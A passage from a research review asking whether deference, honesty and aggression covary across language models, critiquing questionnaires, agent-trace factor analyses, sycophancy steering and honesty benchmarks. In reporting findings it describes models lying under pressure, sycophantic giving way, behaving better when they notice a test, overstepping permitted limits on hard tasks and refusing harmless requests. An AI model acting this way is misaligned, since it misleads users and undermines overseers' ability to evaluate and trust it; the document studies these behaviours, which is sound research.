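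The total scores alone would have given a different impression. In people, honesty-humility correlated negatively with all four dark traits (−0.33 to −0.57). The correlations were also negative in GPT-4 (−0.22 to −0.24), which a researcher could easily have taken as a sign that the questionnaires worked. In GPT-3.5, they were all positive, at 0.40 or 0.41. A habit of picking high or low numbers would explain this better than a real tendency for honesty to go with cruelty, entitlement, rage and psychopathy to an almost identical degree.

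Both studies looked at variation within single models. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 244 models from 49 families, enough to look for a syndrome across models. Its questionnaire used statements adapted for language models because the original human statements proved unsuitable. Four of the Big Five traits merged into a single trait, with correlations of 0.92 or more.

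When four scales correlate this highly, the simplest reading is that they all measure the same thing, probably a tendency to give desirable answers, rather than separate traits that form an extremely strong package. Zierahn and colleagues found that post-training shifts scores towards desirable traits. A sample that mixes models from before and after post-training could show correlated traits for that reason alone, as a mixture of wild and farmed seabream could.

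Differences between models also accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, so the package describes a small part of the data. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of 56 models.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) shows that the pattern of a model's answers to questionnaires, including which questions it declines, can identify the model, though the pattern shifts between English and Chinese. But a pattern that identifies a model doesn't necessarily reveal traits such as honesty, just as a person's handwriting can identify them without showing whether they are honest.

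### A questionnaire written for models

Human traits may be the wrong ones to look for. To test this, Contreras wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted detail. Of these, 240 were statements to rate, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for," and 60 described a situation with four possible responses. The 25 models answered each item repeatedly, each time in a new conversation.

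Contreras planned the statements around 12 themes but grouped them using factor analysis of the ratings. The analysis produced five factors containing 100 of the original 240 statements.

| Factor | How high scorers describe themselves | Statements | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adaptable, structured, engaged | 29 | 0.97 |
| Deference | Keeping to the request, withholding judgement | 26 | 0.97 |
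| Guardedness | Cautious, refusing ambiguous requests | 16 | 0.94 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 10 | 0.93 |
| Verbosity | Adding disclaimers, preambles and offers | 19 | 0.94 |

The factors came out almost the same in each half of the runs and when Contreras averaged each model's repeated answers, so they reflect differences between models. Leaving out one company at a time usually made little difference, although the verbosity factor looked quite different without OpenAI's four models. The number of factors is less certain. A standard statistical rule suggested 19, and Contreras chose five after comparing several solutions. The five-factor model also fitted the full set of answers poorly by the usual criteria.

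Contreras reports two conflicting sets of correlations between the traits. One comes from the factor analysis. The other comes from computing each model's average score on each factor and correlating those averages across the 25 models.

| Pair | Between factors | Between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Deference and guardedness | 0.09 | −0.64 |
| Responsiveness and boldness | −0.35 | −0.63 |
| Responsiveness and deference | 0.19 | 0.43 |
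| Deference and verbosity | 0.38 | between −0.28 and 0.28 |

The other six pairs were weakly related in both the factors and the scores. Guardedness is independent of everything else in the factors, but in the scores, models that describe themselves as more deferential also describe themselves as much less guarded.

Small secondary loadings could explain the difference. Suppose that deference and guardedness are uncorrelated factors, and that every statement loads 0.6 on its own factor and −0.2 on the other. Contreras's rules allow secondary loadings of up to 0.3, so these statements would stay in the questionnaire. Averaging the 26 deference statements and the 16 guardedness statements cancels most of what is specific to each statement, but not the secondary loadings, because they all have the same sign. The two scores then correlate at about −0.56.

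The correlation between scores is the relevant one for predicting one score from another. If the 25 models were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.64 would run from −0.83 to −0.33, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation of 0.43 between responsiveness and deference is less certain, because its interval starts at 0.04, it is one of ten pairs, and several of the models are related.

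These are the best candidates for packages in any of the questionnaire data, but their labels need careful reading. All 25 models disagreed with the deferential description, with averages between 1.01 and 1.98 on the five-point scale, so "more deferential" means disagreeing a little less strongly. Responsiveness draws on 11 of the 12 themes and amounts to being a good assistant, so high scores could also reflect a tendency to give answers that make the model look good.

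The 60 situations covered the same 12 themes as the statements, but a model's score on one format was unrelated to its score on the other, with an average correlation of −0.07. This is a bigger problem, because a disposition should carry over between contexts, and these self-descriptions didn't carry over even between two kinds of question.

### From answers to behaviour

Contreras then compared the self-reports with what the models did. Each model answered 20 ordinary user requests five times, which gave 2,500 responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 on the same five traits. The average correlation between self-report and human rating was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

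Four of the traits had correlations between −0.14 and 0.18. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, although with so few models its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity seems to reflect, if anything, how much unrequested material people noticed in the models' answers, since it hardly predicted the number of words (0.12).

The ratings were consistent enough that a perfect questionnaire could have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in the ratings is not the main reason for the low correlations. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people's ratings of it were the most consistent but still correlated at −0.14 with self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report put it slightly below average in guardedness, but people's ratings put it almost two standard deviations above average.

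Using other language models as judges could have hidden part of the problem. Their ratings of responsiveness correlated with the self-reports at 0.53, while human ratings correlated at 0.18. The difference is only just statistically significant, but it suggests that the self-reports and the AI ratings may both reflect some idea of a good assistant that people don't share.

Han and colleagues had reached a similar result with human traits. They gave 12 post-trained models both questionnaires and behavioural tasks. To test sycophancy, they asked a model to answer a moral dilemma, presented it again with a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether the model switched its answer. Other tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped associations, and whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

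Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Only the largest Qwen model was clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

Persona prompts also changed the answers without much effect on behaviour. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy. A self-regulation persona didn't reliably change risk-taking either. It also lowered self-reported agreeableness and openness, even though both had been associated with higher self-regulation in the earlier comparison. So the self-reported traits in the package didn't change together when the researchers targeted one of them.

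This test was arguably unfair, because broad traits such as agreeableness predict specific acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about the specific behaviour being tested, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions do. The correlation was 0.67 for honesty (the confidence task) and 0.47 for sycophancy. Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing.

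When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation between self-report and behaviour fell only to 0.53 for honesty but vanished for sycophancy (−0.07). The models' answers about sycophancy stayed fairly similar, while their sycophantic behaviour changed completely. Apparently the answers had influenced the behaviour when both were in the same conversation. The remaining correlation for honesty is the best evidence that a self-report can reflect something outside the conversation, but it comes mostly from a few models. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear positive correlation.

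These within-model correlations show whether one model's answers and behaviour shift together as its prompt and temperature change. Han and colleagues also fitted their main analysis to one model at a time. Contreras tested whether models with higher scores behave differently from models with lower scores, which is closer to what a syndrome requires. A questionnaire could pass one of these tests and fail the other, but so far general questionnaires have mostly failed both.

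### What a package of answers is evidence of

A correlation between two self-reported traits across models is evidence that those traits vary together in the models' self-descriptions. Post-training can produce this correlation by teaching some models to describe themselves more flatteringly than other models do. A correlation across the personas of one model is evidence of which traits the model has learned to combine in a character. Both correlations are real regularities, and the one across personas could matter to anyone who uses models to simulate survey respondents.

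Neither kind is much evidence of whether the behaviours go together. Self-reported deference and guardedness correlate at −0.64 across models, but they correlate with human ratings of the same traits at only −0.10 and −0.14, respectively. Because those last two correlations are so weak, the behaviours themselves could have almost any correlation, positive or negative.

A better use of questionnaire data is to compare self-reports of one trait with behaviour on the *other*, so that the two measures don't share a method. If deferential models are less guarded, those that describe themselves as deferential should refuse fewer requests. There isn't much reason to expect this to work, since self-reported deference doesn't even predict how deferential a model seems to people. A researcher who wants to know whether the two traits go together will have to measure both in models' behaviour.

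## Do traits covary in what models do?

Language models that work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps by running commands or searching the web, leave a complete record of what they did. A biologist would have to film an animal around the clock to get anything similar. Researchers can use the agents' records to look for trait packages without asking the models anything.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (September 2026) is the largest attempt so far. The researchers collected 345,667 records from 80 models working on 12 kinds of task, including software engineering, customer dialogue and web browsing. They dropped records that were too short or came from models outside their list, then kept at most 30 for each combination of model, task and scaffold. That left 27,803 records, or about 350 per model.

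The researchers measured 318 features of the records and kept the ones that behaved like traits, rather than choosing the traits in advance. Of the 318, 211 describe actions. A language model labelled every step as planning, reasoning, executing and so on, and the researchers counted how often each kind of action occurred and which kinds followed which. The other 107 features describe language, such as the share of an agent's words that are pronouns, polite phrases or expressions of certainty.

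After using a mixed model to remove the average effects of task and scaffold, the researchers applied three filters.

| Filter | What a feature had to do | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Give similar averages in two random halves of a model's records on one task | 179 |
| Consistency | Rank models similarly on different tasks (average correlation of at least 0.3) | 118 |
| Differences between models | Have a repeatability (R) of at least 0.10 | 79 |

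The most repeatable feature was how often an agent wrote "we", with an R of 0.49. Many action features had an R closer to 0.2, which is low for animal behaviour. But R here describes a single record, and an average over hundreds of records is much more repeatable.

Factor analysis then reduced the 79 features to six factors, two for actions and four for language.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does |
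|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections |
| Absolutist | Uses many words like "never", "all" and "always" |

The factors measure less than their names imply. A model is called "responsible" when it writes as though it were working alongside the reader, but it might still delete the reader's files. None of the factors measures honesty or aggression, and polite wording is at best loosely related to deference.

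Most of the factors seem to be stable. When the researchers left out one kind of task at a time, the two action factors barely changed, while the absolutist factor was the least reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 also appears twice in the published scores, under a dated and an undated name, which provides an accidental check if both entries are the same model. The two sets of scores differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five factors, compared with about 1.1 for two models picked at random, but they differ by 3.0 on the absolutist factor.

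The action factors may not measure what their names suggest. A person labelled 56 of the same steps, and agreement with the labelling model was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For planning it was 0.22. So models differ reliably on the planning factor, but a human reader might not call what it measures planning.

The factors correlated only weakly with the models' self-reported Big Five traits, with an average size of 0.11. More energetic models described themselves as hardly more extraverted (0.07), and models that wrote more considerately described themselves as slightly less agreeable (−0.20, which could easily be chance). This fits Contreras's finding that self-reports barely predicted human ratings of behaviour.

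### Correlations that the factors hide

We can't tell from the six factors alone whether traits are correlated. A factor analysis can describe the same correlations with many different sets of factors, and researchers choose among them by *rotation*. The rotation used here, varimax, makes factors easier to interpret but keeps them uncorrelated, so the planful and deliberate factors are uncorrelated because of the method.

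The behaviours behind them are not. The share of planning in a model's actions loads 0.78 on the planful factor and 0.53 on the deliberate one. The share of reasoning loads 0.30 and 0.95. The correlation these loadings imply is

0.78 × 0.30 + 0.53 × 0.95 = 0.74.

Models that plan more also reason more, and the link is strong. A rotation that allowed correlated factors might well have shown this link. The same calculation for the language features gives a correlation of −0.59 between polite words and words of certainty, so politer models also sound less certain.

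The researchers analysed actions and language separately and don't report how the two sets of factors correlate, but we can calculate this from the scores they list for 78 models. More planful models score lower on the "responsible" factor (r = −0.50), and more deliberate models are more talkative (r = 0.60). Both correlations are large by the standards of animal behaviour research.

The second correlation depends heavily on six older models: three Llamas, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V2.5. They are by far the most talkative models, and all are fairly deliberate. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.30.

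Both scores also come from the same text. If a model writes out its analysis in full sentences, the labelling model labels more of the text as reasoning and the word counter counts more ordinary prose. OpenAI keeps the full reasoning of many of its models private, which may partly explain why almost all of its models score below average on planning. But its open-weight models, whose reasoning is visible, also score low, so this can't be the whole explanation.

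### Independence among nine models?

Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the main traits of models are largely independent. He tested ten small open-weight models on four traits:

- *Reactivity* is how much a model's answers change with the wording or setting of a question.
- *Compliance* is how readily it abandons an opinion over five rounds of pressure.
- *Sociality* is how much it attends to people's feelings without being told to.
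- *Resilience* is how well its answers hold up under overload, contradictory information and false premises.

Among the nine post-trained models, the six correlations between these traits ranged in size from 0.05 to 0.41. Jeong takes this to mean that the traits are independent.

Nine models are far too few to tell whether traits covary. A correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, as Jeong notes, so a true correlation of 0.5 would go undetected about three times in four. The 95% interval for the strongest correlation, −0.41 between reactivity and resilience, runs from −0.84 to 0.35. For the weakest, −0.05, it runs from −0.69 to 0.64. The data are compatible with no correlations between traits, and also with correlations stronger than most of those found in animals.

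Adding the tenth model, which had no post-training, moved the correlation between reactivity and resilience from −0.41 to −0.70. Jeong was right to report it separately, because with so few models, one unusual model can create an apparent syndrome.

Jeong's most interesting comparison is between giving way in arguments about opinions and accepting false premises, which are closer to deference and honesty than anything in the agent records. One false premise was that South Korea had moved its capital out of Seoul. Gemma 2 gave way in every argument about opinions but rejected most of the false premises, while Qwen3 never gave way but accepted more false premises than any other model. Jeong concludes that the two weaknesses work through separate mechanisms.

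These two models show that a model can have one weakness without the other. They don't show that the weaknesses are uncorrelated, because even a fairly strong correlation allows many exceptions. Across the nine models, the correlation between giving way and *rejecting* false premises is 0.07, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.70. The scores for false premises also range only from 0.81 to 0.97, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

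### Habits on everyday tasks

In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each. One language model played the user, and another labelled every record on 23 habits, including whether the agent asked questions first, whether it stated its assumptions and what it did when the user's requirements conflicted.

The habits were very consistent. A profile built from a tenth of the tasks matched the same model's profile on the other tasks 80% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. With half of the tasks, the match was right 90% of the time, and every wrong match was to a model from the same family. This is some of the best evidence that models have lasting differences in behaviour that carry over to new tasks.

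Some traits also seem to occur together. Most GPT and Claude models state their assumptions, and when requirements conflict, they explain the problem and offer an alternative. Qwen and Google models more often mention neither their assumptions nor the requirements they changed. We could call this a difference in candour.

It is mainly a difference between a few companies, though. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, the average similarity was 0.91 to 0.93 within the GPT-5.6, Qwen and Gemma families, and 0.80 across all pairs. The exception was the Claude family, within which it was 0.77. Because of this shared lineage, the 18 models provide much less evidence than 18 unrelated ones would.

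Song and colleagues also used records from 14 of the models to test how closely the habits were associated. Across all 253 pairs of habits, knowing an agent's label on one reduced the uncertainty about its label on the other by only 3.4% on average. The strongest link, at 67%, was between how often an agent searched the web and when it searched. That link is partly a matter of definition, since an agent that never searches gets a "no search" label on both.

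Song and colleagues conclude that most of the habits capture different aspects of behaviour. That is true of single records, but models' *average* habits could still be related. If two habits each had a repeatability of 0.2 and correlated at 0.8 across models but not within them, the raw correlation between single records would be only 0.16.

The significance test doesn't establish a syndrome either, because Song and colleagues shuffled the labels only among records of the same model on the same task. The 88 pairs that passed are therefore evidence only of within-individual correlations.

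### Newer and more capable models

Even a solid correlation across models can come from a third factor that affects both traits. Release date is an obvious candidate, because developers change many things between generations. In the agent records, newer models were more planful (r = 0.42) and much less "responsible" in their wording (r = −0.68). Those two trends alone would make planful models seem less considerate.

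We can estimate how much of the correlation remains among models of the same date. If r_12 is the correlation between the traits, and r_13 and r_23 are their correlations with release date, the *partial correlation* is

(r_12 − r_13 × r_23) / √((1 − r_13²)(1 − r_23²)).

With r_12 = −0.50, this comes to about −0.32. Release date accounts for much of the apparent package of traits, though perhaps not all of it.

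More planful models succeeded at more of their tasks (r = 0.38), and more "responsible" models succeeded at fewer (r = −0.31). The researchers suspect that training for agent work rewards terse, plan-driven text over the conversational style of earlier models. If so, planning and terse wording go together because developers now train for both, and a developer could probably train for one without the other.

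### One judge for both traits

A correlation can also come from the person or model doing the scoring. Teachers who like a pupil may mark both the spelling and the arguments generously, which makes the two skills look related. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*. It is one source of common-method variance, which can also make two questionnaire scores from the same persona correlate.

Suppose that a judge's overall impression of an answer, h, adds to its scores for both sycophancy, s, and untruthfulness, u. If the impression is unrelated to the true levels, then

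cov(s + h, u + h) = cov(s, u) + var(h).

The scores will covary even if the traits don't.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports a result open to this objection. Keough gave 350 prompts to eight versions of Google's Gemini, some demanding praise and others containing false claims. One of the eight, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, scored all 8,830 answers for sycophancy, untruthfulness and failure to refuse. Sycophancy and untruthfulness correlated at 0.40.

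The judge scored all three in the same call, so a halo effect could easily have contributed. Keough acknowledges this and describes the result as co-occurrence within one judge's assessments. Nobody checked the answers against known facts. Because 94% of the answers got the best possible score for truthfulness, a small minority produced the correlation. Longer answers also tended to get higher sycophancy scores.

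The definitions also overlap. An answer gets the worst score for sycophancy if it enthusiastically endorses the user's false or harmful premise, and the worst score for truthfulness if it invents facts *or agrees with the user's errors*. Endorsing a user's bad arithmetic therefore counts against the model on both scores, which guarantees some correlation between them.

The correlation is also across answers, which differ in their prompts and instructions as well as in the model that wrote them. In a third of the tests, the system prompt included an instruction to put truth before agreement, which cut average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16 on the five-point scale. If this instruction also made answers more truthful, the two scores would correlate even if all eight models were identical.

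Whether two traits appear to covary can depend on who scores the answers. Across 73 answers, the correlation between sycophancy and failure to refuse was 0.71 in the human ratings and 0.07 in the AI judge's. The human panel was far from ideal, since it consisted of five people, including Keough and three of his relatives. But three more AI judges, scoring a larger sample, also gave much lower correlations than the people did, between 0.23 and 0.41.

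It would be better to have different judges score sycophancy and honesty, or to check honesty against reference answers. The halo effect then no longer contributes to the covariance, provided the two judges' impressions are unrelated. Song and colleagues took a step in this direction by having their judge label one habit at a time without knowing which model it was assessing. But the same judge labelled every habit, so anything that sways it, such as fluent writing, could still affect several labels.

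### Models that notice the test

Animals may behave differently when they notice an observer. A seabream that sees someone standing over the tank may hide, which would lower several of its scores at once. If some fish are more easily disturbed than others, the observer's presence will make those scores correlate across individuals.

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Suppose every model takes forbidden actions in 20% of cases and misleads users in another 20%, but does neither when it notices a test. A model that notices 10% of tests will score 18% on both, and one that notices 80% will score 4% on both. Across such models, the two kinds of misconduct would be perfectly correlated in testing, even though the models wouldn't differ in ordinary use.

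OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results alongside the findings on test awareness.

Some models may also have recognised that the agent records came from tests. The researchers describe these records as real-world data, but they come from public benchmarks. Recognising a benchmark seems unlikely to change how often a model writes "we", but it is much more likely to change how honestly or aggressively the model behaves. Researchers could reduce this risk by comparing test results with records of ordinary use, or by estimating how often each model notices a test and adjusting for that in the mixed model.

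### Comparing successive versions

Another test is to compare successive versions of one model. If two traits are closely linked, an update that changes one should usually change the other in the expected direction. Differences between companies matter less here because each version is compared with its predecessor.

The published scores for agents allow a rough version of this test. Four lines of models (Claude Sonnet from 3.5 to 4.6, the main GPT models from 5 to 5.6, GLM from 4.6 to 5.2, and MiniMax from M2 to M3) contain 17 updates in total. Planfulness and "responsible" wording moved in opposite directions in 11 of them. A correlation of −0.5 between the changes would produce about 11 such updates, and no correlation would produce eight or nine, so 17 updates are too few to distinguish a fairly strong correlation from none. Release date can also still confound the comparison, because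 every update is newer than the last.

Updates can at least show that a trait doesn't simply follow capability. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the score on a hard science test rose from 62% to 92%, while average sycophancy went from 1.43 to 1.42. In between, the Gemini 2.5 models were clearly more sycophantic than either the 2.0 or the 3.0 generation. (The 3.0 Pro Preview score needs some caution, since that model was judging itself.)

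OpenAI tested two models for a more serious kind of behaviour, overstepping their permitted limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products.

That result covers only one trait. To learn whether restraint goes with candour, researchers would need to score both traits before and after each update. An update could make a model more restrained, so that it took fewer improper actions, but less candid, so that it mentioned obstacles such as a missing file less often.

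Such a result would rule out a link that makes restraint and candour always improve together. It would be only weak evidence against a looser link, because even if changes in the two traits correlated at 0.5, the traits would move in opposite directions in about a third of updates. Part of the gain in restraint might also appear only in tests, if the newer model was better at noticing them.

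## Are deference, honesty and aggression each a single trait?

Researchers need to know that "deference" and "honesty" each refer to one trait before they ask whether deferential models are less honest. Biologists have often got this wrong. Carter, Feeney and colleagues (2013), in *Animal personality*, warn of two mistakes that psychologists had already named. The *jingle fallacy* is giving one name to two different traits, and the *jangle fallacy* is giving two names to the same trait.

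Boldness is one of the most commonly measured animal traits and one of the worst defined. One study tested the same guppies in an unfamiliar open space, when leaving a shelter, and with an unfamiliar object. The results of the first two tests agreed, but neither matched the results of the object test. In another study, researchers tried to measure how boldly sticklebacks behaved next to a predator, but the fish behaved no differently next to an empty compartment, so the researchers renamed the trait as a reaction to altered surroundings.

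Psychologists use two checks against these mistakes. A test has *convergent validity* if it correlates with other tests of the same trait, and *discriminant validity* if it doesn't correlate with tests of different traits. Carter and colleagues point out that a correlation between a boldness test and an aggression test is ambiguous, because the two traits may form a syndrome or both tests may be measuring the same trait.

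Researchers can check whether two traits are distinct by using at least two tests of each. If the boldness tests correlate at 0.7 with each other, and so do the aggression tests, but the boldness tests correlate with the aggression tests at only 0.3, boldness and aggression are probably two related traits. If all the tests correlate at 0.7, they probably measure a single trait.

Using one name for different traits can also hide a real correlation. Suppose a deference score averages two uncorrelated and equally variable behaviours, flattering users and giving way to them, and only giving way is correlated with dishonesty, at 0.5. The combined score will correlate with dishonesty at only 0.5 / √2, or about 0.35.

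### Kinds of sycophancy

Most research on deference in language models is about *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or candour. That definition covers two behaviours, and *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, found many more behaviours under the same name. In 44 of the papers, sycophancy included contradicting a correct answer to agree with a user's mistake. Thirty included adopting the user's opinions, and only 12 included praising the user's abilities, character or work.

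Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviours were. Although 94% of the experts considered sycophancy a significant problem, agreement between individual experts was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. They rated dropping a correct answer under pressure as the most sycophantic behaviour, but were close to neutral on whether a deferential tone was sycophantic.

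The choice of behaviour can change which model looks worst. According to Ye and colleagues, Gemini is the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals. On ELEPHANT, which tests for things like emotional validation and accepting the user's framing, it is the least sycophantic. (Gemini has had many versions, so some of the difference may come from testing different ones.)

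In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for these differences inside models. They compared agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. Most of their examples were simple sums and facts. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so that ignorance wouldn't be mistaken for sycophancy.

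For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over examples with the behaviour and subtracted the average over examples without it. This gave a direction in activation space for each behaviour. They compared the directions using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout.

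This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has two kinds of agreement. It may have one signal for agreeing, of size a, and another for whether the user's claim is true, of size t. If these are at right angles and simply add up, the similarity between the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement is

(a² − t²) / (a² + t²).

This is close to 1 when t is small, as it might be before the model has worked out whether the claim is true, and close to 0 when the signals are about equally strong. A single tendency to agree could therefore produce the same pattern.

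Vennemeyer and colleagues also added each direction to the model's activations as it answered, a method called *steering*. The table gives the average effects across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
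| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering Qwen towards sycophantic agreement didn't make it praise users more, which is fairly convincing evidence that agreement and praise are separate traits, at least in that model.

The results for the two kinds of agreement are harder to interpret. Before steering, the models agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. Each change would look selective even if both kinds of agreement came from one tendency to agree. Turning that tendency up would increase agreement only with false claims, because the models already agreed with every true one. Turning it down would reduce agreement almost only with true claims, because the models already rejected nearly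 all the false ones.

A harder set of questions, based on common misconceptions, partly avoids this problem because the unsteered model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers. Steering genuine agreement still changed that behaviour 2.9 times as much as any other, and the ratio for sycophantic agreement was 4.5. This is better evidence that the two kinds of agreement can change separately, though they separate less cleanly than in the simpler tests.

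Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophantic agreement further, by its supposed motive. They presented 948 situations involving social pressure to the model Gemma-2-9B-it, using a neutral prompt and three sycophantic personas for each situation. One persona agrees out of warmth, one to win approval, and one to avoid conflict.

The personas' answers were hard to tell apart. GPT-4o-mini sorted them into five categories with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised approval-seeking 72% of the time but conflict avoidance only 18.7% of the time. A simple classifier using the answering model's internal activations separated the personas perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

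Each persona had its own system prompt, so the classifier may have achieved perfect separation just by detecting which prompt the model had read. To address this, Jain and colleagues removed the persona prompts and used situations designed to produce each type of agreement. The classifier was still right 96.7% of the time, though Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it may have relied on differences in how the situations were worded.

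They also found that the three types share a main direction and differ mostly in smaller ones. So there may be one general tendency to agree, with variations, and the evidence for three separate traits is weaker than the evidence for separating agreement from praise.

Flattery and giving way may still correlate across models, because careful developers may train against both. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), models prompted to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three parts of the scale, even though people liked one part (excitement) and disliked another (obsequiousness). To find out whether deference is one trait across models, researchers have to measure several kinds of deference in the same models and compare how the models rank on each.

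### Being wrong and lying

Honesty has a more serious naming problem, because many tests of it measure knowledge. If a model gives 1812 as the date of a battle fought in 1814, it may be lying or mistaken.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test to separate honesty from accuracy. They call a model *accurate* if its beliefs are true, and say that it *lies* if it states something it doesn't believe, intending someone to accept it. A "belief" is an answer the model gives consistently when it has no incentive to say anything else.

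Each of about 1,500 examples puts the model in a situation that encourages a false statement, such as writing a misleading press release. Separately, the model is asked about the same fact three times in a neutral way, with two additional questions if the answer is yes or no. Another language model extracts the claims from its answers, and a program compares them. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief the model expressed in its neutral answers. Evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies.

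This definition has an odd consequence, which *Did you lie?* (2026) spells out in its instructions for judging lies. A true statement can be a lie if the model believes it to be false. Suppose a model is right about yes-or-no questions with probability a, and lies with probability l whether or not its belief is right. The probability that it says something false is

(1 − a)(1 − l) + a × l.

A model whose beliefs are correct 90% of the time, and which lies 10% of the time by stating the opposite of what it believes, makes false statements 18% of the time. A model whose beliefs are correct 80% of the time and which never lies makes false statements 20% of the time. The second model is more honest but less reliable. So if a model's statements become less accurate after an update, that is evidence of less honesty only if its beliefs stayed the same.

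Ren and colleagues tested 30 models that were current in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest.

The negative correlation may be partly an artefact. By this definition, a model without a consistent belief can't lie, and smaller models had consistent beliefs less often. A small model could therefore score well on honesty because its beliefs are inconsistent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) averaged the score only over examples where honesty is well defined, and found that larger open-weight models were generally more accurate but not consistently more honest. Both studies support treating accuracy and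 honesty as different traits, even if larger models aren't less honest.

There is also some evidence of convergent validity. Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes, some involving honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and others dishonest ones. Models that preferred the honest outcomes tended to lie less (a correlation of about −0.52). When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

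But the benchmark combines several behaviours that may not belong together. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six categories, including one that tests whether a model sticks to a falsehood it has already told and another that asks it to write disinformation. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), training against deception halved the lies that two models told under pressure from a persona, but reduced false statements in requested texts by only about a quarter. The study classifies writing disinformation on request as a question of harmlessness, not honesty towards the user.

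A benchmark that counts writing disinformation on request as lying could also be measuring deference, because a model that follows every instruction will write the disinformation. If researchers then correlate scores on this benchmark with scores on a compliance test, they may find that more deferential models score as less honest because both tests measure obedience.

Other tests of deception measure different things. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares several scores with human ratings of 60 dialogues. The score that best matched the ratings measures how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth. A model could do badly on it by leaving out important facts, without saying anything false, whereas MASK doesn't count omissions.

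*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that its scores for deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour are strongly correlated in most models. However, both scores rise as the questions get harder, so this correlation is across questions rather than across models.

A model's honesty may also depend on what it stands to gain. *DecepEval* (2026) tests nine frontier models on professional tasks, with and without inducements to deceive. Inducements increased deception in every model, but they also changed the models' rank order. Some models that rarely deceived under neutral conditions became more deceptive than others once there was an inducement. The general increase alone would be compatible with a single trait, but the change in order suggests that a neutral test may not show which model is more honest when there is an inducement to deceive.

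### What would count as aggression?

The evidence on aggression is much thinner. Jeong's four traits, Contreras's five factors and the six factors from agents' records do not include it, and Serapio-García and colleagues measured it only by questionnaire. This is too little evidence to say whether aggression in language models is a single trait.

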